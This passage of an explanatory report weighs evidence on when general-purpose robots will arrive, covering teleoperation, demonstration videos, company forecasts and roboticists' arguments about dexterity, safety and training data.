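# Testing robotics timelines: what evidence would show whether general-purpose robots will arrive soon

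## What is being forecast

A general-purpose robot can do many different manual tasks, including in places and with objects that were not in its training, without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. It could clear a kitchen in the morning and pack boxes in the afternoon. Billions of people do physical work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a human worker at a fraction of the cost. Some forecasters and company heads think such machines are a few years away, but some leading roboticists expect them no sooner than the late 2030s.

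People who argue about when robots will "arrive" disagree partly about technology, but they often have different events in mind, so some of their disagreement is only apparent.

### The robots already at work

Factory robots have long counted as multipurpose. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles statistics on them, uses an official definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". But an arm can take on a new task only after an engineer writes it a new program. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots could do at the start of 2026, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. If the frame arrives a hand's breadth out of place, a purely scripted arm repeats the same movements and misses the joint.

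Robot vacuums do better on that count, since they can work in homes their makers never saw, but they manage this by doing only one task. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for robot vacuums and lawnmowers at about $10 billion, and take this as a sign of how much people would pay for a machine that could do a wider range of tasks.

A single-task robot can also handle quite difficult material. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that spent 18 hours in an industrial laundry pulling white towels from a heap and folding them. The company claims a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput. If the claim holds up, the robot is reliable, but only at one task. A general-purpose robot must do a wide range of tasks and cope with unfamiliar surroundings. It does not need legs or a head, although most companies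 trying to build one have chosen a humanoid shape.

### How a robot learns to load a dishwasher

Loading a dishwasher is a good example because it sounds easy and several companies have tried it. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, an announcement from a Californian maker of humanoids, describes the difficulties. The robot has to separate stacked plates, turn a glass around, sometimes pass it from one hand to the other, and place each item in the rack to within about a centimetre. Some dishes are slippery or fragile, and every load is different.

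Nobody can write out a script for all of that, so engineers train a program, called a policy, that turns what a robot senses into movements. In the most common method, people operate the robot to perform the task many times, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its movements resemble these demonstrations. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, used this method to train a pair of robot arms to fold a T-shirt, and got two policies with somewhat different success rates from the same demonstrations.

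A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to output robot movements. Anthropic describes such policies as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. In the kitchen, the input would be a picture of the sink and the words "load the dishwasher", and the output would be a stream of commands to the joints. Figure's Helix is a VLA. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes the three parts of its second version, Helix 02: one interprets language and plans the task, another turns sensor readings into joint movements 200 times a second, and a small third network corrects balance and coordination 1,000 times a second.

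Figure stresses that the same Helix model had already folded towels and sorted packages, and that it learned to load a dishwasher with "no special-case engineering, just new data". This is evidence of range, because one way of building a policy now covers chores that would once have needed separate programs. But the new data were about loading dishwashers, so we learn little from the result about how the model would handle a chore for which nobody has collected data.

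Roboticists use the word "transfer" for success on objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data. For a robot loading a dishwasher, this might mean handling a rack from another manufacturer, a machine that is already nearly full, or plates with dried food on them instead of fresh. People hardly notice such changes, but a policy can fail on much smaller ones. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a fixed set of starting positions. After reorganising their laboratory, they tested it again with the same shirts, task and starting positions, and it failed all 8 times. A policy that still worked 65% of the time would fail eight times in a row only about once in 4,400 tries, so a change in the room is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

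Skills are also hard to transfer between embodiments, the bodies that policies control, such as a single arm, a pair of arms or a humanoid. Wai-keung Fung, of Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) why a physical skill can't be installed on a new machine like an app. A fixed arm can reach across a table without risk of falling, but a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to make the same reach. One robot may have touch sensors in its fingers while another has only cameras. Some knowledge does transfer, such as what a shirt looks like and where its shoulders probably are, and the Open X-Embodiment research project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot in the hope of making more of it transfer. A skill shown on one body is therefore weaker evidence about other bodies than a new software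 ability is about other computers.

The last term is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a remote human. Companies use it to produce training data and to do work that the policy cannot yet do, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes the first use, profiling a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a robot. In the second use, the robot is closer to a hand tool, and official definitions reflect this. ISO (2021), the international standards body, lists a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" that lacks some of the characteristics of a robot, and the definition of a robot that the IFR takes from the same standard includes "a degree of autonomy".

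### Three dates

These terms make it possible to distinguish three events that people treat as one when they say robots will arrive in some year.

One is the first demonstration, when a robot does the task once, somewhere, under conditions that its makers chose. Even this is harder to date than it looks. *The Robot Household Marathon Experiment* (2020) already describes earlier research robots that loaded a washing machine, swept a floor, baked cookies and made pancakes. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019) describes a competition task in which a robot had to clear plates and small spoons from a table into a dishwasher, with extra credit for opening the door and adding detergent. Tao's *After doing the laundry, Figure AI humanoid robot loads the dishwasher* (2025) reports that Figure's robot loaded one in early September 2025. A few months later, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher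 in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain noted that Figure's robot handled only the larger items, so someone who required cutlery in the load would not yet have counted the task as done.

The next event is reliable, unaided performance in unfamiliar places. A robot at this stage can load the dishwasher night after night in a kitchen that no engineer has prepared, with nobody watching through its cameras. The 2020 paper on the marathon experiment already treated long autonomous operation as a separate problem that takes "considerable robustness". According to a late-2026 feature in the Hindustan Times, it is much easier to build a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and harder again if the kitchen is greasy. On the evidence that Rivière and Denain had in February 2026, dishwasher loading had not reached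 this stage. Figure had shown no transfer to new kitchens. Another company, Sunday, claimed that its robot worked in houses it had not seen, but the robot was still in an early test phase.

A forecast can also be about widespread use. Software can spread to millions of users within days of release, but building robots takes factories, motors and batteries. Even with a perfect policy for loading dishwashers, most kitchens would not have a robot for some time. Denain and Rivière wrote a report on how long that might be. People also have to want a robot at the price it sells for.

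Suppose, for illustration, that a robot is first filmed loading a dishwasher in 2025, that a robot able to do it unaided in almost any kitchen appears in 2032, and that a tenth of households own one by 2041. One person could say that dishwasher robots arrived in 2025 and another that they will take until 2041, even though both agree on all of these facts and so have nothing to bet on.

The events also don't have to come in that order. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, was renting out humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households. A forecast of paying customers for humanoid cleaners by 2026 would have been right, even though humans pilot the robots remotely. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026),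 a reporter's first cleaning ended early after the robot stalled repeatedly, and a co-founder blamed heat that had shut down the remote controller's equipment. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in the city by 2027 and to phase out the human technicians later, around 2028 or 2029.

Sales figures can be similarly misleading, because most of the humanoids shipped do no chores. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of those shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies gathering training data, according to the Hindustan Times.

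### Why a video is weak evidence

Most people learn about robots from short videos, usually made by the manufacturer. Rivière and Denain found that companies often show bedroom-tidying robots at up to ten times their real speed. They also struggled to judge how slowly one robot put earphones into their case, because the clip's playback speed varied so much. They singled out Figure's uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages because most demonstrations are short and heavily edited.

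A viewer also cannot tell from a video who is controlling the robot. In 2026 a San Francisco software engineer posted a video of a Tau robot cleaning her home, which drew 4.1 million views. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*, she explained in a follow-up video that a person had operated the robot remotely throughout. Koch, however, says that an AI controls the robots under the supervision of technicians, who supply most of the direction and can step in. The video is consistent with both accounts. Similarly, Fortune (2025) noted that none of the tasks that Neo, a home humanoid from the company 1X, performed for a Wall Street Journal reporter was autonomous. These cases need not involve deceit. SBS's *Hidden labor behind humanoid robots* (2026) argues that the public sees very little of the human work that goes into training and running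 these machines.

Even an honest, uncut, autonomous video at normal speed shows a success without the number of attempts. Figure used plastic dishes in its four-minute dishwasher run, which it said involved "no resets and no human intervention". Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* quotes that claim with a warning about messier kitchens. The Decoder pointed out that the company gave no error rate and did not disclose how many takes it needed.

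Suppose a robot gets each of the 61 actions right 95% of the time, independently, and cannot recover from a mistake. It would complete the whole sequence in about 4% of attempts (0.95^61 ≈ 0.044), or about one in 23. A film crew would probably get its video within an afternoon, but an owner who ran the robot once every evening would get a finished job only about 16 times a year. A robot that got each action right 99.9% of the time would finish 94% of the time, but a video of one successful run would look the same for both robots. These figures are not estimates of Helix's performance, because real robots do recover from some errors, and Figure says that Helix does.

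Counting attempts helps only if people agree on what a success is. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them called it a failure and the third called it a success. Research papers, like marketing, can also leave out the number of attempts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs or the starting conditions.

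Staged athletics are even weaker evidence. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot that has practised a routine in simulation can perform it superbly until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. A good video does show that a robot can do the task at least once in that setting, which is evidence about the first demonstration. For the later dates, Fung suggests asking whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar object and how long it works before someone has to step in, though a four-minute video can hardly show the latter.

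### The fast and the slow schedule

This report uses "fast schedule" for the view that general-purpose robots able to do most ordinary manual tasks will exist by about 2030, and "slow schedule" for the view that they will not exist before about 2036. People who hold these views use their own dates and wordings.

"Exist" here means that some robots do the work reliably and unaided in unfamiliar places. The fast schedule could therefore be correct even if hardly anyone owned a robot, as long as a few hundred were doing the work this way. An impressive video in 2029 would not prove it right, and neither would a million humanoids in homes if people were operating them remotely. Someone who believes the slow schedule can still expect many towel-folding robots long before 2036.

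Someone who expects the first such robot in 2033 holds neither view. The definitions leave this gap because evidence from the next few years might distinguish an arrival in 2030 from one in 2036, but probably not 2031 from 2033. The phrase "most ordinary manual tasks" is also imprecise. It clearly covers loading a dishwasher, including the cutlery, as well as most other housework and much warehouse and factory work. A robot would not need to perform surgery to qualify. One that could clean a kitchen and fold laundry but not cook a meal would be a borderline case.

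## The case for a fast schedule

People who expect general-purpose robots soon rarely give a date for their arrival. They have instead promised narrower milestones, each by its own date: a product on sale, a 90% success rate, a robot with "human-level" ability, and a robot that builds other robots. Most of these people sell robots or the chips inside them, but some optimists sell neither. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* opens with the judgement that workable humanoids "do not look far off", though it adds that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

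### Predictions with dates

The best-known prediction came from Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus. In Davos on 22 January 2026, he said he expected Tesla to be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, according to the transcript in Gigafact's *Elon Musk* (2026). Tesla would first have to be confident that the robot was very reliable, very safe and able to do a very wide range of things. "You can basically ask it to do anything you'd like," he said. If Tesla met those conditions on time, general-purpose robots would exist well before 2030, the approximate date in the fast schedule.

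Musk has since described the same deadline in different ways. On an October earnings call, he said Tesla would start delivering Optimus to other companies at the end of 2027, beginning with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Before then, Tesla had to fix the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure it didn't wear out after a month. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk talked about homes again, saying that Optimus could reach them in roughly a year and that Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*).

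Musk has missed earlier dates. Mishra (2026), in *Optimus robots will be on sale to public*, a short news summary, notes that in 2024 he expected sales in 2025. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 robots that year, and a year later he put the number at several hundred, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). Fortune (2025) gave the 2025 target as several thousand, which Tesla would also have missed. Musk also has a large stake in the product's success. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that he told shareholders in December that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, a figure he called a rough guess.

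Elon Musk made his largest claim at a G20 meeting in North Carolina around the start of September 2026. Carrasco (2026) reports that he predicted at least a billion robots within ten years, and the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita adds that each would produce at least five times as much as a human. Together they would do the work of at least five billion people by 2036. For robots to be that widespread by then, general-purpose robots would almost certainly have to exist several years earlier.

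Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the earliest date. Asked at the CES technology fair in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to reach human-level ability, he answered "This year" (TechSpot, 2026). The claim is hard to test because "human-level ability" could mean walking, grasping or a full day's housework. Goldman (2026), in *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*, notes that he described that moment as around the corner in 2025 and "nearly here" a year later. Nvidia earns about $10 billion a year from the part of its business that supplies robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, according to Rzeczpospolita.

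Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot to be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years, or before the end of 2028, according to the late-2026 feature in the Hindustan Times. He argues that dexterity is the missing piece, and that once a robot can reliably perform single dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex jobs. Assembling a humanoid would be a severe test of dexterity, since Optimus, for example, has roughly 10,000 unique parts. But success on a production line that engineers had arranged for the purpose would not show whether the robot could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

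In *The One Nine Thesis*, an essay from around the start of 2026, Rintamaki said he believed that robotic manipulation "could be human speed" with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world by the end of the year. ("One nine" is engineers' shorthand for 90%.) A robot that met this standard could still fail at one job in ten, and he said only that robots could reach it, not that they would. He called the claim very provocative, and admitted that robots were not yet that fast or that reliable and that the tests for measuring this were primitive.

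Huang's and Rintamaki's deadlines both fall at the end of December 2026, and neither claim looks likely to come true. In October, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, said that his company and others were running factory pilots, but that robots still had to become more general and efficient before anyone could use them on a large scale. He said this in an otherwise very optimistic speech, reported in China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

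### Wang Xingxing's 80% threshold

Wang is the most useful of these forecasters to follow because he has said what would count as success and has repeated his forecast often enough for us to see it change. He too calls the event a "ChatGPT moment", after the chatbot that brought AI to the general public in late 2022.

In August 2025 his test was fairly easy. A humanoid would have to hand a bottle of water to a particular person in a crowd, in an unfamiliar place, on its owner's instructions, according to Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*. By November he had made it much harder. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) reports that the robot now had to carry out about 80% of the tasks that people gave it in speech or writing, in a real setting that it did not know. In December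 he added a second 80%, for the share of unfamiliar settings in which the robot could do this, as Huanqiu's *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"或在未来一两年到来* (2025) reports. He has kept to that version since. His dates have moved around more:

| When Wang spoke | How far away he put the moment | Dates implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to five years | 2026 to 2030 | Liu and Qiao |
| December 2025 | One or two years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Huanqiu |
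| August 2026 | Two to three years at best, five to ten at the slowest | 2028 or 2029 at best, 2031 to 2036 at the slowest | China Daily |
| October 2026 | Possibly a year or two | 2027 or 2028 | China Daily |

In the eight months between December 2025 and August 2026, Wang moved his earliest date more than a year and a half later. He had already adopted the harder test by December, so it can't explain the change. Then, in under two months, he moved the date about a year earlier. He credited GPT-6, OpenAI's new model, and said that his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". Forecasts that change this much are better evidence of Wang's latest impressions than of what will happen in 2028.

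Wang's interest in selling robots does not fully explain his dates. He gave his most cautious range the day after Unitree's shares closed up 460% on their first day of trading, when a bolder one would have pleased his new shareholders. Infobae's *Qué es el momento ChatGPT para los robots* (2026) quotes Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant who found Wang notably sober about what the machines could do.

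A robot could meet this threshold while succeeding at only 64% of everything asked of it, if it managed 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar homes and nothing in the rest. Reports of Wang's words differ on whether the robot must do four chores out of five, or succeed at a chore four times out of five. In the first case, an owner could learn which chores to leave to the robot, but in the second, the owner would have to check every job. So a robot could meet the threshold on Wang's schedule without doing the reliable, unaided work that the fast schedule requires. Meeting it would still be strong evidence for the fast schedule, because no robot has yet come close to handling such a range of tasks in unfamiliar places.

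### Broad training instead of one task at a time

All these dates rely on an analogy with chatbots. Researchers once built separate systems for translation, summaries and answering questions, until single models trained on vast amounts of varied text beat most of them. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the bold claims about humanoids rest on the idea that the same advances can give robots humanlike movement.

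A policy trained only on shirts must learn everything from its shirt demonstrations, including what cloth looks like and how it hangs. Pretraining on a wide range of images, text and movements should give it most of that knowledge in advance. Each new chore would then need fewer demonstrations, and at some point a plain instruction would be enough. The startup Physical Intelligence reported signs of this in one of its models, although the company later found some relevant examples in the training data.

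Engineers still disagree about how to do the pretraining. In an August 2026 speech, Wang He, the founder of the Chinese robot company Galbot, said that a VLA can learn only from recordings that include the robot's movements, and that such recordings are scarce. A world model, he said, learns to predict how a scene will unfold and can learn from enormous quantities of ordinary video, but it doesn't learn how many degrees each joint should turn (China Electronics News, 2026). Galbot is trying to combine the two.

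This step leads to fairly definite predictions. Gao Jiyang, a Chinese robotics entrepreneur, measures how general a robot is by how much extra training it needs for a new job. He says that a long task now takes about 10 hours of extra training and that the industry could cut this to one hour in 2027. Wang He expects robots to do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks in 2028 with no specialised training. If a new task still took around 10 hours at the end of 2027, Wang He's date would look doubtful, because his prediction requires that figure to fall to zero for most everyday tasks within the following year.

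### More data

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had been recording robot movements on anything like that scale. Optimists think companies can now make up the shortfall in several ways. The Shanghai company AgiBot opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024, where people operate robots remotely in mock rooms, including a convenience store. In San Francisco, the startup Asimov pays workers to wear sensors during an ordinary day and offers customers a free first home cleaning in order to record it. Simulation costs much less per hour of practice, and world models may make it more realistic, though they do poorly on situations outside their training data.

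Rintamaki argues that most of these sources are still tiny. 1X had recently used 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought companies could increase such amounts more than a hundredfold within a year. A hundredfold increase in teleoperation would mean 7,000 hours. At the $40 to $60 an hour he quotes for good data, that would cost $280,000 to $420,000, which a well-funded company could easily afford.

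He does not think teleoperation alone can supply enough training data. A given word has the same form every time it appears in text, but two plastic cups from the same factory differ in wear and lighting, so robots will need more data than chatbots did. A million hours of teleoperation at his prices would cost $40 million to $60 million. He therefore expects progress to come from combining human video, simulation and real deployments with some teleoperation. Not all optimists agree about the mixture. According to one reader of the essay, the roboticist Sergey Levine believes that nothing really substitutes for a robot's own experience.

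Tesla plans to get that experience by having 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks and using the results to train the next model. Musk said in October that this is necessary because Optimus has no equivalent of the huge fleet of cars that supplies driving data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. If 10,000 robots practised for 10 hours a day, they would produce 100,000 hours of data daily, over a thousand times 1X's 70 hours. On this reasoning, data should stop being the main constraint in 2027, and policies trained on that data should handle many jobs in 2028 that nobody has demonstrated. Much depends on how varied the data is, though, because 10,000 robots in one building will encounter far fewer kinds of kitchen than the same number in people's homes. The plan also requires robots that survive months of practice.

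### Cheaper robots

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, a drop of 72%. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. Consumer drones created a market for small, strong motors, and electric cars did the same for batteries.

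Lower prices let more people work on the problem with more machines, though they do not themselves improve a robot's control policy. Gao says a few dozen robots practising together by trial and error can raise success on a task to 99.9% and refine movements from centimetre to millimetre precision. Thirty Unitree humanoids would have cost about $2.5 million at the average 2023 price and about $700,000 at the average 2025 price. An experiment that only a large company could once afford is therefore becoming affordable for a university laboratory.

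The 72% drop in average price probably overstates the trend. An average also falls when a company sells more of its small, basic models, and Unitree's now start at $4,900. If the average kept falling at the same rate, 47% a year, it would reach about $3,400 in 2028, which is less than the cheapest humanoid costs today. A more modest prediction is that capable humanoids will sell for around $20,000 in 2027 and 2028. 1X's Neo is already priced at that level, and Musk has given a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus once it is produced at full scale.

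Optimists disagree about whether the hardware is good enough. In August 2025, Wang called it "more than adequate" and said the AI was the problem (Zhang, 2025, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*). Musk considers the hand the main design problem, because fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. If Musk is right, falling prices for today's robot bodies are weak evidence of what a robot that can do most manual work would cost.

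### AI that speeds up robotics

The last argument for a fast schedule is that robotics can now advance faster by drawing on general AI. A general AI model can handle some of a robot's reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already controlled a robotic arm, though it wasn't built to do so. Such models might also speed up robotics research by writing control software, building simulations and sorting through data. Wang reports good results from trying GPT-6 on all kinds of robots. He says GPT-7, which China Daily expects in 2027, might completely solve the field's current bottlenecks.

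If so, the gains should appear in 2027, soon after the new model's release, and Gajewski's self-assembling robots should follow in 2028. Robots that build robots would also ease the shortage of factory labour that might otherwise keep a billion-robot forecast from coming true. But Wang's good results don't measure how much faster research now goes, and much of that research still has to run on real machines, which can't repeat a movement thousands of times in seconds as simulated robots can.

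Wang's own account of the main bottleneck also gives reason to doubt his hopes for GPT-7. *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in August he described a robot that reaches for an object, seems almost to have it, and then cannot correct the final small error by touch. A better language model would help the robot decide what to pick up, but it is much less clear that it would help the robot grasp it.

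## The case for a slow schedule

The problem Wang described, a robot hand that can't make the last small correction by touch, is central to the case for a slow schedule. Many people who make that case build robots themselves. They generally accept that general-purpose robots will exist one day, but doubt that companies will build them soon by training ever larger policies on videos and demonstrations.

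### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers found it easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make one see and move like a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so these feel effortless to us and we underestimate how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we find it hard.

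Running and dancing are simpler for robots than most work. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds that year, faster than any human. But when a robot runs, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when a robot picks them up. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics, whose robots were doing parkour on YouTube a decade ago, said that "the hard stuff is useful work", according to Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026).

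In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks for a "Humanoid Olympics", such as making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. An eight-year-old would find most of them trivial. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing 10 of the tasks. But the company needed 176 demonstrations for the sock task, and its robots succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. In January 2026, Holson set harder tasks, including making a bed and hammering a nail. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

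Optimists have a good reply to Moravec's paradox. Recognising faces and speech was also easy for people, and computers did it badly for decades until engineers trained systems on large datasets. So the paradox explains why a robot's backflip is little evidence that it can do housework, but it gives no reason to expect a robot that does housework in 2040 rather than 2030.

### Hands that cannot feel

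Rodney Brooks has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In his September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues against the analogy between robots and chatbots. He agrees that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But each time, he says, engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. This was possible because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch, and there is no established way to record, store or play it back.

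A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, even though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. In 2025, both Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids on video of people at work, which records neither touch nor muscle forces.

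Still, she did light the match. A reader of the essay also brought up Kim Stenger, a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks answered that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires, and that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and find the right object without looking. How much touch matters depends on the job. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, points out that a robot can fold a towel with hands that only open and close and are accurate to a few centimetres, which may be why towels were among the first things robots learned to fold.

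Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, partly because he has rarely seen a new technique go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. He predicted in March 2025, and again in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He thinks his earlier forecasts were a little too optimistic, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he promises to track this one until 1 January 2036. His claim about profit is easier to check, because people could disagree about whether a given hand is "pathetic".

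The best reply is that engineers are already giving robots touch. *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*, an AFP report published by NDTV, describes hands with a delicate grip and sensors that detect contact with human skin. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* claims that the top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand attached, which lets a person handle objects with the robot hand while its touch sensors record the contact. If companies collected such data on a large scale, Brooks's objection to learning from cameras would no longer apply to them. He told one reader that he did not object to using other sensors.

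That would leave his ten-year rule, which generalises from older methods and could fail if AI speeds up engineering. But a hand that can move like a human one also has to be durable, and it needs a control policy that can use it. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Musk's complaints about Optimus's hands suggest this was still a problem in late 2026.

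### Large robots fall hard

Brooks's other argument is that today's walking humanoids are unsafe to be near. They are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If the correction fails, the legs can swing with a lot of energy and hit anyone nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and he expects nobody to certify one for use around people until someone invents a safer way for it to walk.

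A large humanoid is much more dangerous than a small one when it falls. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks says it therefore needs eight times the energy. He may be understating the danger. The taller robot needs eight times the force for the same acceleration, but it also falls twice as far, so its fall releases sixteen times the energy (2³ × 2). Falls are also hard to rule out. Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a humanoid called Digit, found that after thousands of steps a circuit board in some robots' legs had begun to flex. When one of these robots crouched, a cable came loose and the robot fell over.

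Manufacturers are trying to make robots safer around people in several ways. 1X makes its home robot light and soft to reduce injuries, although it is excluding families with young children from its testing programme. Agility keeps its working robots behind barriers but plans to let them operate outside them soon, slowing or stopping when a person comes near. In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone who appears to work for Agility called 24 months a "conservative timeline" for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks replied that he did not expect it that soon. If counted from the essay's publication, the 24 months end in about September 2027.

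The simplest answer is to use wheels. A wheeled base doesn't topple when the power fails, and Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have one. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but a general-purpose robot doesn't need legs, so his argument is a weak objection to the fast schedule. Wheels would not solve every safety problem. John Black of Brain Corp, which makes single-task robots such as floor cleaners, told AFP, according to NDTV, that policies like VLAs are unpredictable "black boxes" and "nowhere close" to the safety levels required.

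### LeCun and Hurst on training data

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own AI company, made a more sweeping objection at Davos in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of the talk, he said that "absolutely none" of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He also said that the robots' kung fu routines are computed in advance.

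LeCun's reason is that "language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). Text consists of a limited set of pieces that already carry meaning, so a model can learn a great deal by predicting the next one. Video is continuous and full of irrelevant detail. As a camera pans across a lecture hall, no model can predict each face that will come into view. LeCun says a model trained to predict every pixel will produce either a blur or a pretty picture that gets the physics wrong. He thinks a robot should instead predict only what matters for its actions, such as whether a glass will tip over. He compares robots with a ten-year-old who can clear the table and fill the dishwasher on the first try.

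Robots have made some progress towards LeCun's standard since then. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model nearly managed to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the company later found some relevant training data for that task. In August 2026, the startup Generalist said that its latest model could do a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI, another startup, soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra's control of a robotic arm is also evidence of progress. If these results hold up, knowledge from earlier training carries over to movement better than LeCun expected. But a robot that needs one demonstration still falls short of his ten-year-old, who needs none. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved the problem of unfamiliar backgrounds, but he gave a backpack with buckles instead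 of a zip as an example of what is still difficult.

Chatbots are also a precedent for doubting such objections. Brooks acknowledges that, without experience of the things words refer to, they did far better than anyone had expected. Many researchers had expected that no machine could master language without such experience.

LeCun objects to a method, which doesn't commit him to a slow schedule. He says that one of his world models learned from about 100 years of ordinary video and then needed little extra data to control a robot, even on tasks that were new to it. If he is right, his own company could build the general-purpose robot, perhaps quite soon, so he has an obvious interest in making the claim.

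Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said in October 2026 that he expects it to take 10 years, until about 2036, before robots do useful work in homes, according to Newsroom America. He considers the idea that more training data will solve the problem "fundamentally flawed." His company sells humanoids, which makes his pessimism more credible, but it sells them for industrial work, so doubts about home robots do little harm to its business. The best test of his view is whether robots get better at unfamiliar tasks as their makers add data. If a policy trained on ten times as much data still fails at most unfamiliar tasks, Hurst is probably right.

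### Goldberg's 100,000 years

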